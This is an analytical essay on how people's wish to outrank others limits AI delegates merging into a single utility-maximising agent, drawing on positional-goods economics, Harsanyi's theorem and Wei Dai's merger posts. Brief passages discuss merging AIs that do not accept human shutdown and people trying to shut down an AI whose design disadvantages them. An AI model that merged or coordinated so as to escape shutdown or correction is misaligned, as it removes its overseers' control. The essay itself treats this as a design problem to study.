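# Status goals and positional goods as a limit on merging AI delegates

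## Positional goods, rank and the merging of AI delegates

An AI delegate is an artificial agent that bargains and acts for one person, its principal. If everyone had a capable delegate, the delegates could settle many disputes that people now settle badly or leave alone. Several delegates might also merge into a single agent that controls their pooled resources and pursues an agreed combination of their principals' goals. Many people want to rank above others, which looks awkward for such a plan because only a few can hold the top ranks. Economists have written about this wish since Thorstein Veblen in the 1890s, and since the 1970s much of the discussion has used the term "positional goods".

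For example, the delegates of two principals, Ana and Ben, might agree on how to use the pair's land, how to invest their savings, and what each principal will pay if the other falls ill. But if Ana and Ben each want to be the richer of the two, no agreement can satisfy both, however clever the delegates are. Doubling both fortunes would not change who is richer, and an exactly equal split would give neither of them what they want.

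### How a merger would work

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running an organisation pursue their own goals. Dai thought that AIs could merge without that drawback. Two AIs would build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and physical assets. Each original AI has to check the new one only once, during its construction, whereas trading partners have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts for as long as they trade.

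A person's utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A weighted sum multiplies each person's number by a fixed weight and adds the results. Scaling the weights to add up to one gives a weighted average, which ranks outcomes in the same order. Suppose one plan for the land gives Ana 6 and Ben 4, and another gives Ana 8 and Ben 5. The second plan is a Pareto improvement on the first, meaning that at least one person gains and nobody loses. Any positive weights favour it, so an agent that maximises such a sum never passes over a Pareto improvement it could carry out.

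A third plan gives Ana 5 and Ben 9. With equal weights, the merged agent prefers this plan to the second by 7 to 6.5. If Ana's weight is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4, it picks the second plan by 6.8 to 6.6. Whenever the two principals really disagree, the outcome depends on the weights, so the delegates have to bargain over them before merging. Each delegate will compare the proposed deal with its principal's fallback, which is what that principal expects to get without a merger.

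Dai conjectured, without a formal model, that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one agent to gain from cooperation. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai pointed out that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change how it works seems unable to merge with one that does not accept the same control. Principals who insist on keeping an off switch could therefore run into this problem even if they don't care about rank. If the delegates can solve it, and can verify and build the merged agent, Ana's and Ben's wish to be the richer may still stand in the way. Whether it does depends a good deal on exactly what they want, which the literature on positional goods may help distinguish.

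### Hirsch's positional economy

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) without defining it crisply. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, pieced together a definition from Hirsch's use of the term. Hirsch divided the economy into a material and a positional part. The material economy covers output that people can keep producing with less and less labour, including services that machines can take over without loss of quality to the customer. The positional economy covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or that get worse when more people use them.

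Some of the limits Hirsch described are physical: nobody can paint another Old Master, and a natural landscape is hard to add to. Others are social, and Hirsch divided these into two kinds, a distinction that matters for Ana and Ben. Direct social scarcity applies when people enjoy a thing because it is scarce, as with status symbols or the satisfaction of being above others. As the thing becomes more common, each unit gives less satisfaction. Incidental social scarcity applies when people enjoy a thing for its own qualities but other users spoil it. Crowds may leave an "undiscovered" beach as beautiful as before, but they end the seclusion its visitors came for. Hirsch also put shared leadership in this class, because he thought people enjoy leading less when they do it jointly.

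On Tyssedal's reading, these cases all involve positional goods in Hirsch's sense, which are scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a drop in quality, at least in the short or medium term. The word "positional" refers to how people get such goods. If two homes come up for sale in a sought-after neighbourhood, they go to the two households able and willing to pay most, so getting one depends on a household's place in the distribution of income. Getting a job depends in the same way on a person's place in the distribution of qualifications.

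When more people want a positional good than can have it, Hirsch saw three possible outcomes. If nothing limits access, the good becomes crowded: a new suburb fills up, and a further suburb then cuts it off from the countryside that made it attractive. If property rights or zoning limit access, the good is in effect auctioned, and the price rises until only the richest bidders remain. Hirsch's main example was leisure land. The third outcome, seen in top jobs, is a longer obstacle course, in which employers screen harder and candidates study for longer while the number of top jobs stays the same. Holt (2016), in *Three Distributive Problems of the Twenty First Century*, explains that sharing these jobs out is not an easy remedy because a leader's authority diminishes as more people hold it.

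All three can waste effort, and Hirsch traced the waste to the way markets offer choices. Each buyer picks among small adjustments, but no one can choose between the overall situations they add up to. Holt quotes Hirsch's summary that "choice in the small does not provide choice in the large". A merged agent that controls all the bidders' pooled resources can choose in the large. It can leave the second suburb unbuilt, or fill the top jobs without making everyone take another degree, but it still cannot produce more of something whose supply is fixed.

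Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, argues that Hirsch's category of positional goods is far too broad. Only 500 people can run Fortune 500 companies, but the number of firms and good jobs is not fixed, and someone who cannot afford Manhattan can live perfectly well in Omaha. This criticism of Hirsch's examples seems right to me, and it seems to apply to degrees outside a few elite universities too, because awarding more of them need not destroy their value.

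Lee's advice to opt out works because such goods have substitutes. A person who wants to live in a pleasant city can choose Omaha, but Omaha won't satisfy someone who wants to live somewhere better than their neighbours do. Similarly, if Ana wants to be richer than Ben, nothing else is a close substitute.

### Rival definitions

Most economists now follow Robert Frank, who calls a good positional if its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with other goods of the same kind. A suit or a house can be positional in this sense even though tailors and builders can make more of them. Frank's definition and Hirsch's both cover the highest places in a ranking, since the number of those places is fixed. But access to the seashore is positional only under Hirsch's definition, because people value it for the sea and not for how it compares. Tyssedal also notes that comparison need not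 involve rivalry. For example, a pair of headphones can sound worse to its owner after an hour with a better pair, no matter who owns the better pair.

Philosophers mostly use a third definition. In *More on Positional Goods*, Harry Brighouse (2004) introduced a paper he wrote with Adam Swift, which defines positional goods as those whose absolute value to their possessors depends on their possessors' place in the distribution. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence, which all help people win something else. Brighouse and Swift inferred that taking some of the good away from those who have the most benefits the rest, at least in one respect. Tyssedal's counterexample has ten candidates and three attractive jobs. If the differences in education shrink but the ranking stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If all ten become equally educated,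 employers must choose between them some other way, but there are still only three jobs. Similarly, a merged agent could end a competition for credentials without increasing the number of attractive jobs.

Ugo Pagano's definition is the narrowest and the closest to the dispute between Ana and Ben. In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, Pagano limits the term to goods like status and power, where one person's positive consumption requires someone else's negative consumption. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, cannot be anyone's superior. When Friday arrives, Robinson can consume superiority, but only if Friday consumes inferiority. Scarce natural goods are not positional in this sense, because Robinson could enjoy a fine beach without Friday, and the two could share it equally.

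Pagano puts the condition in numbers. When one person consumes a unit of a private good, everyone else consumes zero of it; with a pure public good, such as clean air, everyone else consumes one unit as well; with a pure positional good, others consume minus one. Pagano then asks how much of such a good a society should produce if it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, which is also the task of a merged agent. For two people the answer is that production should continue until

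Ana's marginal value − Ben's marginal value = marginal cost,

where each value is the amount of an ordinary good that the person would give up for one more unit of superiority. If the two care equally, the left side is zero, and spending anything on Ana's superiority is a waste.

When one person moves up a ranking, someone else moves down, but the utilities people attach to those places need not be constant-sum, because one side's gain may be larger or smaller than the others' loss. As Alberti, Secco and Nagar point out in *Positional Non-Cooperative Equilibrium*, the person below may feel the loss more or less strongly than the person above feels the gain. If Ana cares about coming first far more than Ben does, for example, it matters which of them gets the place. The paper's formula does not capture this, since it divides a fixed total of status among the players whatever their individual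 sensitivities.

### Which wants are wishes for rank

A principal who tells a delegate "I want to be richer than Ben" could mean several things, some of which are unrelated to rank.

Ana may want a scarce thing for its own sake. If there is only one house on the shore and the richer bidder will get it, she has a reason to be richer than Ben. Once she has that house, or another she likes as much, she no longer cares how much money he has.

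She may also want relative wealth as a means to power or safety, because a richer Ben could outbid her, sue her or push her around. Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, asks whether people care about rank for its own sake or only for what it brings, and describes a model in which they care only for what it brings. People in the model care only about their own and their children's consumption, but the wealthiest women marry the wealthiest men and couples share their wealth. Everyone therefore saves to get ahead of rivals, and an observer who saw only the saving would think they valued rank for its own sake. The same people save less under a custom in which men inherit their rank. Postlewaite, Mailath and Cole, in *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth Into Economic Models*, apply the idea to the choice between work and leisure.

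A merger could remove wants of this kind by changing what wealth is good for. If the merged agent guaranteed Ana every protection that a larger fortune would buy, and she then stopped minding that Ben was richer, she had cared about relative wealth only as a means to that protection. But she might still mind. Postlewaite grants that evolution may have given people a taste for rank itself, since high-ranking animals tend to eat and mate better. *Social Status in Economic Theory* (Truyts 2008) suggests that a direct taste for status may work as an emotional shortcut to its material benefits. If so, the taste can persist after status stops bringing those benefits.

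That leaves status goals, where a person wants to rank above other people as an end in itself. These goals take at least three forms.

One is the wish for a larger gap, which Truyts traces to James Duesenberry. In 1949 Duesenberry made a person's utility depend on their own consumption divided by a weighted total of other people's. Someone with this wish gains from each extra pound of their own and from each pound that Ben loses.

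Another is the wish for a higher ordinal rank, which Frank modelled by adding a person's place in the distribution to the utility function. Here a lead of one penny is as good as a lead of a million. Ties cause trouble, because in Frank's version people who all consume the same amount all hold the highest rank. Truyts reports a repair by Ed Hopkins and Tatiana Kornienko. Leaving out a constant, a person's status is

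γ × (share of people at or below them) + (1 − γ) × (share strictly below them),

where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. For two people the sums are short. If Ana leads, she gets (1 + γ)/2 and Ben gets γ/2. If they tie, each gets γ. At γ = ½ the total is 1 either way. Above ½ a tie produces more status in total than a lead does, and below ½ it produces less. So even for two people who care about nothing but order, a good deal hangs on how much a tie disappoints them.

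The last form is the wish to be esteemed as superior. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, as distinct from power and financial success. Everyone could in principle be highly respected. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tested whether that would satisfy people. They told 226 students, in groups of five, that their group had rated their status at 4 or 6 on a seven-point scale, and that the others had averaged 4 or 6. Students with a 6 reported higher well-being when the others had a 4 than when everyone had a 6, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than those in groups where everyone had a 4. But the students believed that the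 ratings would decide who led a later exercise, so some of them may have welcomed a high relative score for the chance to lead.

The merged agent can transfer money from Ben to Ana, but it cannot transfer Ben's esteem. The delegates never pooled that esteem, and it is worth having only if Ben gives it freely.

These wants can occur together. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) proposes that people value a thing more when others want it and cannot have it. In one of its experiments, participants offered nearly 50 percent more for a custom T-shirt after the experimenters publicly barred some randomly chosen people from buying one. So Ana may bid high for the house on the shore partly because she wants to be by the sea and partly because she wants Ben to be disappointed, and her delegate may find it hard to tell how much each want adds to her bid.

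### Three questions

That two people cannot both have something settles less than it may seem to. Ana and Ben cannot both own the only house on the shore, yet a utility function can perfectly well include the house, and their delegates can agree on who gets it and what the other receives instead. Status goals may or may not behave in the same way, and three questions about them need separate answers:

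1. Can everyone's status goal be satisfied at once?
2. Can a joint utility function represent status goals, so that a merged agent has something definite to pursue?
3. Once the delegates have taken every other gain from cooperation, do status goals still give them a reason to compete?

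## What a joint utility function does with a wish to rank first

A status goal takes one extra term in a person's utility function. For principal i, let

uᵢ = vᵢ(xᵢ) + sᵢrᵢ.

Here xᵢ is everything the principal gets apart from rank, and vᵢ is how much they value it. The score rᵢ is based on their place in the ranking, and sᵢ is how strongly they want a high score. Suppose the scores always add up to the same total. For Ana and Ben, the leader could score 1 and the other 0, with ½ each for a tie.

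If principal i has weight wᵢ in the merged agent's weighted sum, the part of the sum that concerns rank is the total of wᵢsᵢrᵢ over all the principals. For two people whose scores add up to 1, it equals

Ben's ws + (Ana's ws − Ben's ws) × Ana's score.

If the two products are equal, the bracket is zero and rank adds the same constant whoever leads. The merged agent then divides the land and the money as if nobody cared about rank, though one of the two may end up ahead as a side effect. If Ana's product is larger, the joint utility is higher when she leads, so the agent gives her first place. In a larger group, it assigns places in order from the largest product to the smallest.

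Ana's weight and her utility function affect joint decisions only through their product. The units of a utility function are arbitrary, so her delegate could double every number in hers and halve her weight without changing any decision.

This rule assumes that the agent can assign places without lowering the rest of the joint utility. If Ana and Ben compete to be richer, putting Ana first may mean giving her money that would add more to the joint utility in Ben's hands. Suppose they have £100 to divide, each values money at its square root, and the weights are 0.4 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben. Without status goals, the best split is about £31 for Ana and £69 for Ben. To put Ana a penny ahead, the agent has to split the money almost equally, which lowers joint utility by about 0.14. If s is 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, the product of weight and s is 0.8 for her and 0.6 for him. The difference of 0.2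 is greater than the loss, so the agent makes Ana richer. If her s falls to 1.8, the difference is only 0.12 and Ben stays ahead, even though Ana's product is still larger.

If the scores do not have a fixed total, the merged agent may prefer a tie even when the two products differ. For example, under Hopkins and Kornienko's measure of status with γ at 0.6, it makes Ana and Ben equal unless one product is more than 1.5 times the other, assuming equality has no other drawback.

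A joint utility function can represent status goals without contradiction, but it cannot satisfy them all, because somebody has to get the low scores.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 is the best-known reason for the delegates to use a weighted sum rather than, for example, a function that favours equal outcomes. The theorem concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

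Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state it with two assumptions. One is that each individual's evaluation of prospects, and the group's, obeys expected utility theory, which rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
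- Independence: mixing the same chance of some further prospect into both A and B leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if a prospect lies between a better one and a worse one, some gamble on those two is better than it and some other gamble is worse.

Under the other assumption, Ex-Ante Pareto, a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. Given both assumptions, the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Epstein and Segal (1992) explain in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that Harsanyi's original condition required only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members are. This weaker condition is enough for a weighted sum, but the stronger one allows all the weights to be positive.

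A small case shows where the adding comes from. Ana wants a boat, Ben wants a piano, and for the moment neither minds what the other gets. One coin toss decides whether both get their wish or neither does. A different coin toss decides which one of them gets it. Ana has an even chance of her boat either way, and Ben has an even chance of his piano, so both are indifferent between the two tosses and the group must be too. If the group's utility is zero when neither gets anything, then

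value of both wishes = value of Ana's alone + value of Ben's alone.

The general theorem holds even if people care about each other's fortunes. An outcome describes everyone's situation, so Ana's utility can depend on whether she is ahead of Ben. Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences from the sum for moral reasons, but the theorem does not require this.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that would serve everyone. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the goals people would have if they knew more and had thought longer.) The post uses slightly different axioms, one of which requires at least one pair of options on which everyone has the same strict preference. If Ana and Ben cared only about leading, no such pair would exist, because whatever pleased one would displease the other. The Pareto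 condition would then put no limit on how the merged agent treated them. They do care about other things, so the condition does limit the agent, but it cannot settle who should lead.

The discussion under the post includes a good example of what delegates lose by departing from a weighted sum. Suppose plan P gives Ana 0 and Ben 4, plan Q gives each of them 1, and plan R gives Ana 4 and Ben 0. The merged agent is equally likely to face a choice between P and Q or between Q and R. An agent that protects whoever is worse off picks Q both times, so each principal expects 1. An agent that adds the utilities with equal weights picks P in the first case and R in the second, so each principal expects 2, and both delegates would prefer this agent.

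Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a group violates the Pareto conditions only by a small margin, its utility function stays within half that margin of some weighted sum of its members' utilities. Delegates can therefore add a slight preference for equality without moving far from Harsanyi's formula.

### When no weights select a shared outcome

In the example with plans P, Q and R, Ana and Ben both do well because each expects to win about half the time. But they may compete for first place overall only once, and then the weighted sum has a problem that better weights cannot fix.

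Each plan the merged agent could carry out can be plotted as a point on a graph, with Ana's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. The outer edge of these points is the utility frontier, where neither person can gain unless the other loses. When Ana and Ben divide money and each extra pound matters less to them than the last, the frontier is curved. Each pair of weights then selects one point on it, and a small change in the weights changes the outcome only slightly. In the £100 example without status goals, equal weights give each of them £50, while weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give Ana about £52 and Ben about £48.

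If only first place is at stake, the frontier is a straight line. Ana leading is the point (1, 0), Ben leading is (0, 1), and lotteries between the two give the points in between. With equal weights, every point on the line has the same joint utility. If Ana's weight is 0.51 and Ben's is 0.49, the merged agent has Ana lead for certain, and if the weights are reversed, it has Ben lead. The delegates may well want the midpoint, where each person has an even chance, but no weights make the merged agent prefer it to every other point. Letting Ana and Ben lead in alternate years has the same problem if each values leading half the time half as much as leading all the time.

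Wei Dai described a case of this kind in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008), two months after proposing that AIs could merge. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each, so they have something to gain from a deal.

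Suppose a merged agent could reach the paperclip target with probability 0.95 and the staple target with probability 0.94. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it will make only paperclips. An AI that wants staples can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. Adjusting the weights doesn't help. A slightly higher weight on staples makes the two goals tie, and any higher weight leaves the paperclip AI with nothing.

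A coin toss between the two goals would give each AI about a 0.47 chance of achieving its own, and both might well accept that. But a merged agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to toss the coin. With equal weights, it values the toss at 0.945, the average of 0.95 and 0.94, and it can get 0.95 by making paperclips. An average can never be higher than both of its inputs, so such an agent never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational agent but agree to merge into one that is irrational under standard decision theory.

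A wish to be the richer of two people has the same structure, with the threshold at just over half the wealth. Dai's AIs are an extreme case because they want nothing else. If Ana and Ben have plenty of other things to gain, Ben's delegate may accept second place as part of a package. Whether it does depends on how strongly Ben feels about rank and on what else the package contains, which might include a payment for coming second.

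### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond raised a moral version of the problem in 1967. In his example, which Epstein and Segal set out, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens with equal claims to it. The government can give the good to one of them or toss a coin. If it counts the citizens equally, it is indifferent about who gets the good, and the independence axiom then makes it indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the good to the first citizen. Many people would think the coin toss better, because it gives both a fair chance.

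A commenter on the post about CEV gave a harsher version of the example, in which six people want the last slice of pie and one of them likes pie slightly more than the rest. A fair-minded host would roll a die, but the sum of utilities is higher if the person who likes pie most gets the slice for certain. A merged agent does the same when it gives first place to whoever has the largest product of w and s.

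Diamond and Dai both challenge the independence axiom as applied to a group. Diamond's example relies on a view about fairness, which a defender of Harsanyi can reject, while Dai's relies only on what each side will agree to. Ben's delegate needs no theory of fairness to turn down a deal that guarantees Ben second place, if Ben has a decent chance of coming first without it. Dai's challenge seems to me the more serious one for a voluntary merger.

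Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that accidents of birth and life history already distribute talents and advantages by lottery, and he asked why an official lottery should be any fairer. Whatever its merits as moral philosophy, this reply would not give Ben's delegate a reason to merge, because the delegate already knows how the first lottery turned out for Ben and bargains from that result.

Epstein and Segal sided with Diamond and derived a group utility function without the independence axiom. They assumed that when a group ranks two options equally but its members disagree about them, the group strictly prefers an even lottery between the two. They also assumed that swapping the probabilities of two equally ranked options makes no difference to the group. Together with their other conditions, including a strong Pareto condition, these assumptions lead to a function quadratic in the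 members' utilities.

A simple joint utility function multiplies Ana's expected utility by Ben's. If each wants only to rank first and Ana is certain to do so, the product is 1 × 0 = 0. A lottery with equal odds gives ½ × ½ = ¼, so an agent with this function would choose to hold the lottery.

Once the coin has favoured Ana, an agent that starts its calculation afresh has the same reason to toss again, and it could go on tossing forever. To prevent this, Epstein and Segal have the group take account of the chances people had before the draw. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. But after the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2, a product of 24. Giving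 the loser both units of money would raise the product to 10 × 3 = 30, so an agent that maximised the product again would abandon the plan.

To keep to the plan, the agent has to change its function after the toss to

winner × loser + 12 × winner + 2 × loser.

This gives 172 for the original division of the money and 156 for the revised one. The extra terms still count the loser's earlier chance of winning. Such an agent is coherent, but its builder must make sure it keeps abiding by the results of past draws.

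### Drawing lots before the merger

A simpler repair is for the delegates to hold the draw themselves before they fix the weights, then build an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with whichever weights the draw selects. In Dai's example, the two AIs would toss a coin and build an agent that makes either paperclips or staples. That agent has no reason to toss again, because its utility function contains only the winning goal.

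The discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* includes a general version of the repair. Delegates can agree on any point on the frontier, including one on a straight stretch, and reach it by drawing lots between agents that each maximise a weighted sum. A variant builds the agent first and makes its utility function depend on a later coin toss. Another participant agreed that the procedure works but found it unsatisfying, because the original agents have to pick the lottery themselves and the merged agent does not embody what they jointly wanted. This is a fair complaint about the theory of group preferences, but it matters less to delegates, who want a good deal for their principals and can accept an agent that does not reflect how they reached that deal.

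The draw need not put much of Ana and Ben's wealth at risk. If they start out as equals and care equally about rank, the draw could decide who gets a weight of 0.51 and who gets 0.49. The loser then comes second but still gets about £48 of the £100. In Dai's example, the loser has only one goal, so it gets nothing of value.

The repair's most important requirement is that the odds of the draw match what each side could expect without it. In another version of the paperclip example, from the same discussion, the target is 90% and each AI has a 30% chance of winning a fight. If the winner of a draw can be sure of reaching its target, both AIs gain from any draw that gives the paperclip AI between a 30% and a 70% chance. Dai's near-even lottery is the natural choice when the two are evenly matched, but they could settle on others.

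A contest for rank usually leaves less room for both sides to gain from merging, because someone comes first whether or not they merge. If Ana would win an open contest with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.2, her delegate will seek at least 0.8 in a draw for first place and his will seek at least 0.2. Only those same odds satisfy both, so merging saves them the resources they would have used in the contest but improves neither one's chance of winning.

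The delegates must also roughly agree on those chances. Dai gave an example in which differing beliefs prevent a merger. Two AIs find a locked safe and must pay $1 for each combination they try. Each values the dollar at 2 and the contents at 3, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each AI expects 2.7 from trying its combination, which is more than the dollar is worth to it. Dai had proposed in an earlier message that a merged agent should average the original AIs' beliefs as well as their utilities. That agent would give each combination a probability of 0.45 and expect only 1.35 from trying either, so it wouldn't try them. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

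Something similar can happen with rank. If Ana's and Ben's delegates each believe their own principal has a 90% chance of coming first, both will turn down an even draw, and no other odds would satisfy them both. Capable delegates that share their evidence may disagree less than people do. But the disagreement in Dai's example comes from different priors (the beliefs an agent holds before it sees the evidence), and sharing evidence may not remove all of it.

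Finally, the draw works only if nobody can predict or escape it. A participant in the CEV discussion pointed out that people who could tell from an AI's design that they would lose would have a reason to try to shut it down. The result therefore has to be unpredictable even to a delegate that knows every detail of the procedure. Both delegates also have to hand over their principals' resources, or bind themselves in some other way, before they see the result. Otherwise the loser's delegate can walk away if its principal's fallback is better than second place.

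### Unequal "measure"

The weights so far have come from bargaining or drawing lots. Dai later suggested another reason why one person's rank might count for more than another's. On some views in physics and philosophy, people can differ in "measure", which is roughly how much each person's experience counts in reality as a whole. For instance, someone who appears in many simulations might have more measure than someone who appears in few. If people do differ in measure, Dai argued, competition for status is not literally zero-sum.

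In an AI-written explanation that Dai posted with the argument, person A has a measure of 2, person B has a measure of 1, and the winner of a contest gains 10 while the loser loses 10. Weighted by measure, a win for A comes to 2 × 10 − 1 × 10 = 10, and a win for B comes to −10. Measure is one more factor in wᵢ, so the rank part of the sum stops being constant for the same reason as with any other unequal weights.

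Dai was writing about how far people should indulge their competitive drives. Dai also gave a more ordinary reason to indulge them sometimes, which is that these drives are among people's values and deserve to prevail when this does little harm to their other values. Commenters mostly criticized the argument from measure. One imagined Alice and Bob, who have 95% and 5% of the measure but don't know which of them has more. Alice reasons that she probably has the 95% because she is Alice, and takes Bob's pie, but Bob could reason the same way and take hers.

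Another objection was that people who interact belong to the same computation. If simulators run Elon Musk a thousand times, they also run the people he talks to, so it is hard to see how he could be more real than they are within a conversation. Another commenter doubted that there is a universal total for measure to weight, since preferences belong to individuals, and thought it more likely that people see status along different dimensions, in which case one person's gain in perceived status can exceed another's loss.

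Even if the argument from measure is sound, it probably matters little for a voluntary merger. Ana's measure does not change Ben's chance of coming first if the talks fail, so his delegate has no reason to accept a lower weight because of it.

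## The costs of status contests that a merger can save

Ana's and Ben's delegates cannot put both of them in first place, but they may be able to save what the two would spend on competing. Economists often analyse such spending with Gordon Tullock's model, in which rivals spend money or effort to compete for a prize that only one can win. In the simplest version, which Corchón sets out in *The theory of contests*, each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, and nobody recovers what they spent.

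Suppose that coming first is worth 10 to Ana and 10 to Ben. If she spends A and he spends B, she expects

10 × A/(A + B) − A.

An extra unit of spending raises her expected winnings by 10B/(A + B)², so she keeps spending until that amount falls to 1. Ben does the same, so they spend equal amounts and the condition becomes 10/(4A) = 1. Each spends 2.5, wins half the time and expects a net 2.5. If they instead toss a coin for the prize and spend nothing, each expects 5.

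When n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n² and expects a net gain of V/n². Ten rivals for a prize worth 10 spend 0.9 each, or nine tenths of the prize in total. Each expects a net gain of 0.1, while a fair draw would give each an expected gain of 1.

The waste is smaller when spending has less effect on the result. For example, if chances depend on the square root of what each rival spends, the waste halves. But people often spend more than the model predicts, as *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reports from a long series of laboratory experiments. The figures also assume that the rivals are risk-neutral and don't care about each other's wealth. Someone who is pleased to see a rival waste money gains less from a truce.

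Some of the spending may not be waste. If Ana and Ben bid for a rare title by paying its owner, the owner gains whatever they lose. *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2024) finds that, under a standard condition on buyers' valuations, a seller of such goods profits most by sorting all the participating buyers into different levels. The seller earns money from the rivalry, and will want its delegate to get something in return for ending it. A merger of everyone saves the labour and materials that a contest uses up, but payments between members are not a cost to the group.

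### Spending more to keep the same rank

Most people who compete for status do so by buying houses, cars and clothes rather than by entering a formal contest. These purchases affect how other people's possessions look by comparison. Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, calls this side effect a positional externality. If some job candidates start wearing expensive suits, the others make a worse impression on interviewers, although their own suits are as good as before. They can catch up by buying expensive suits too, but then everyone has paid more and nobody stands out.

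Status contests are a worse problem for some goods than for others. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. He reports that most people pick the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one, most pick the four weeks. People with these preferences will work too much and spend too much on housing, because extra space improves their relative position much more than extra leisure does.

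Frank compares this to an arms race. Two rival countries care about consumption at home, but falling behind in weapons is more dangerous than falling behind in consumption, so both keep arming and neither becomes safer. An outline of his 2008 article, *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), concludes that an arms control agreement could make all sides better off. Individuals have more trouble reaching such an agreement. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank says that private solutions are often impractical to negotiate, a difficulty that capable delegates might remove.

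Frank points out that if people cared about relative position equally in every area of life, there would be no arms race, because anyone who pulled ahead in one area would fall behind in another. If Ana worked longer to afford a bigger house, she would gain rank in housing but lose just as much by having less leisure than Ben. They might still disagree about who should come first, but there would be no excess spending on houses for a truce to prevent.

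Some of the spending on houses is useful, unlike the lost stakes in Tullock's contest, because a house that is bigger than its owner would otherwise have chosen still has useful rooms. Frank argues that envy is not the main cause of these races, because how much people spend relative to others often determines what else they can get. In the United States, a family that spends less on housing than others in its community may have to send its children to a below-average school. A merged agent could end that part of the race by changing how children get into schools, even if it did nothing about status goals.

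*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models the pursuit of rank as a game. People have different incomes, and each divides their income between one visible good and everything else. They care about how much they consume of each, and about their rank in consumption of the visible good. In equilibrium, richer people buy more of it, so everyone has the same rank in visible consumption as in income. Yet everyone spends more on the good than they would if nobody cared about status, and everyone is worse off. Nobody can cut back alone without being overtaken by someone slightly poorer.

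Suppose richer people would buy more of the visible good even if nobody cared about status. The delegates can then agree that each principal will spend exactly what they would have spent without that concern. The ranking stays the same and everyone has more left for other things, so nobody has to accept a lower rank or a coin toss. The agreement must be binding, because once others have cut back, a principal could overtake them cheaply.

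General prosperity does not solve the problem in this model. Hopkins and Kornienko found that in a richer society almost everyone spends more on the visible good, and a person with any given income is worse off. In their 2002 working paper, the visible good also takes up a larger share of income. Greater equality can make people with low incomes worse off because they spend more on display. When incomes are closer together, passing the next person takes less extra spending, so everyone has to spend more to defend their place. But *Status, affluence, and inequality* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2009) shows that everyone can gain if all incomes rise and the gaps between them do not shrink.

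These results depend on people caring only about their rank. In *Cardinal Sins?*, Hopkins (2021) lets them also care about the size of the gaps between them, and finds that greater inequality can then increase display and lower welfare at every income. He also notes a weakness of the older model, in which people's spending responds only to those poorer than themselves. Several studies, however, have found that when the rich spend more, people below them do too. Frank describes the same pattern in housing, where larger houses at the top change what the next group down considers acceptable. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, though cheaper credit or lower building costs could also help explain the growth.

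Whether everyone would agree to end a status contest depends on how people feel about being ahead of others. Hopkins finds that if people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, the spending plan with the highest total welfare makes everyone better off than the contest does. If they dislike gaps in both directions, the same plan leaves the rich worse off. He compares the rich in this case to a factory that pollutes a river and suffers none of the damage downstream. Delegates for the rich would refuse the plan unless the others compensated them.

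### Why costly contests happen anyway

If deals can save so much, it is odd that rivals ever fail to make them. The political scientist James Fearon raised this puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two sides bargaining over $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and the costs of war to the two sides are c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

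p − c_A and p + c_B.

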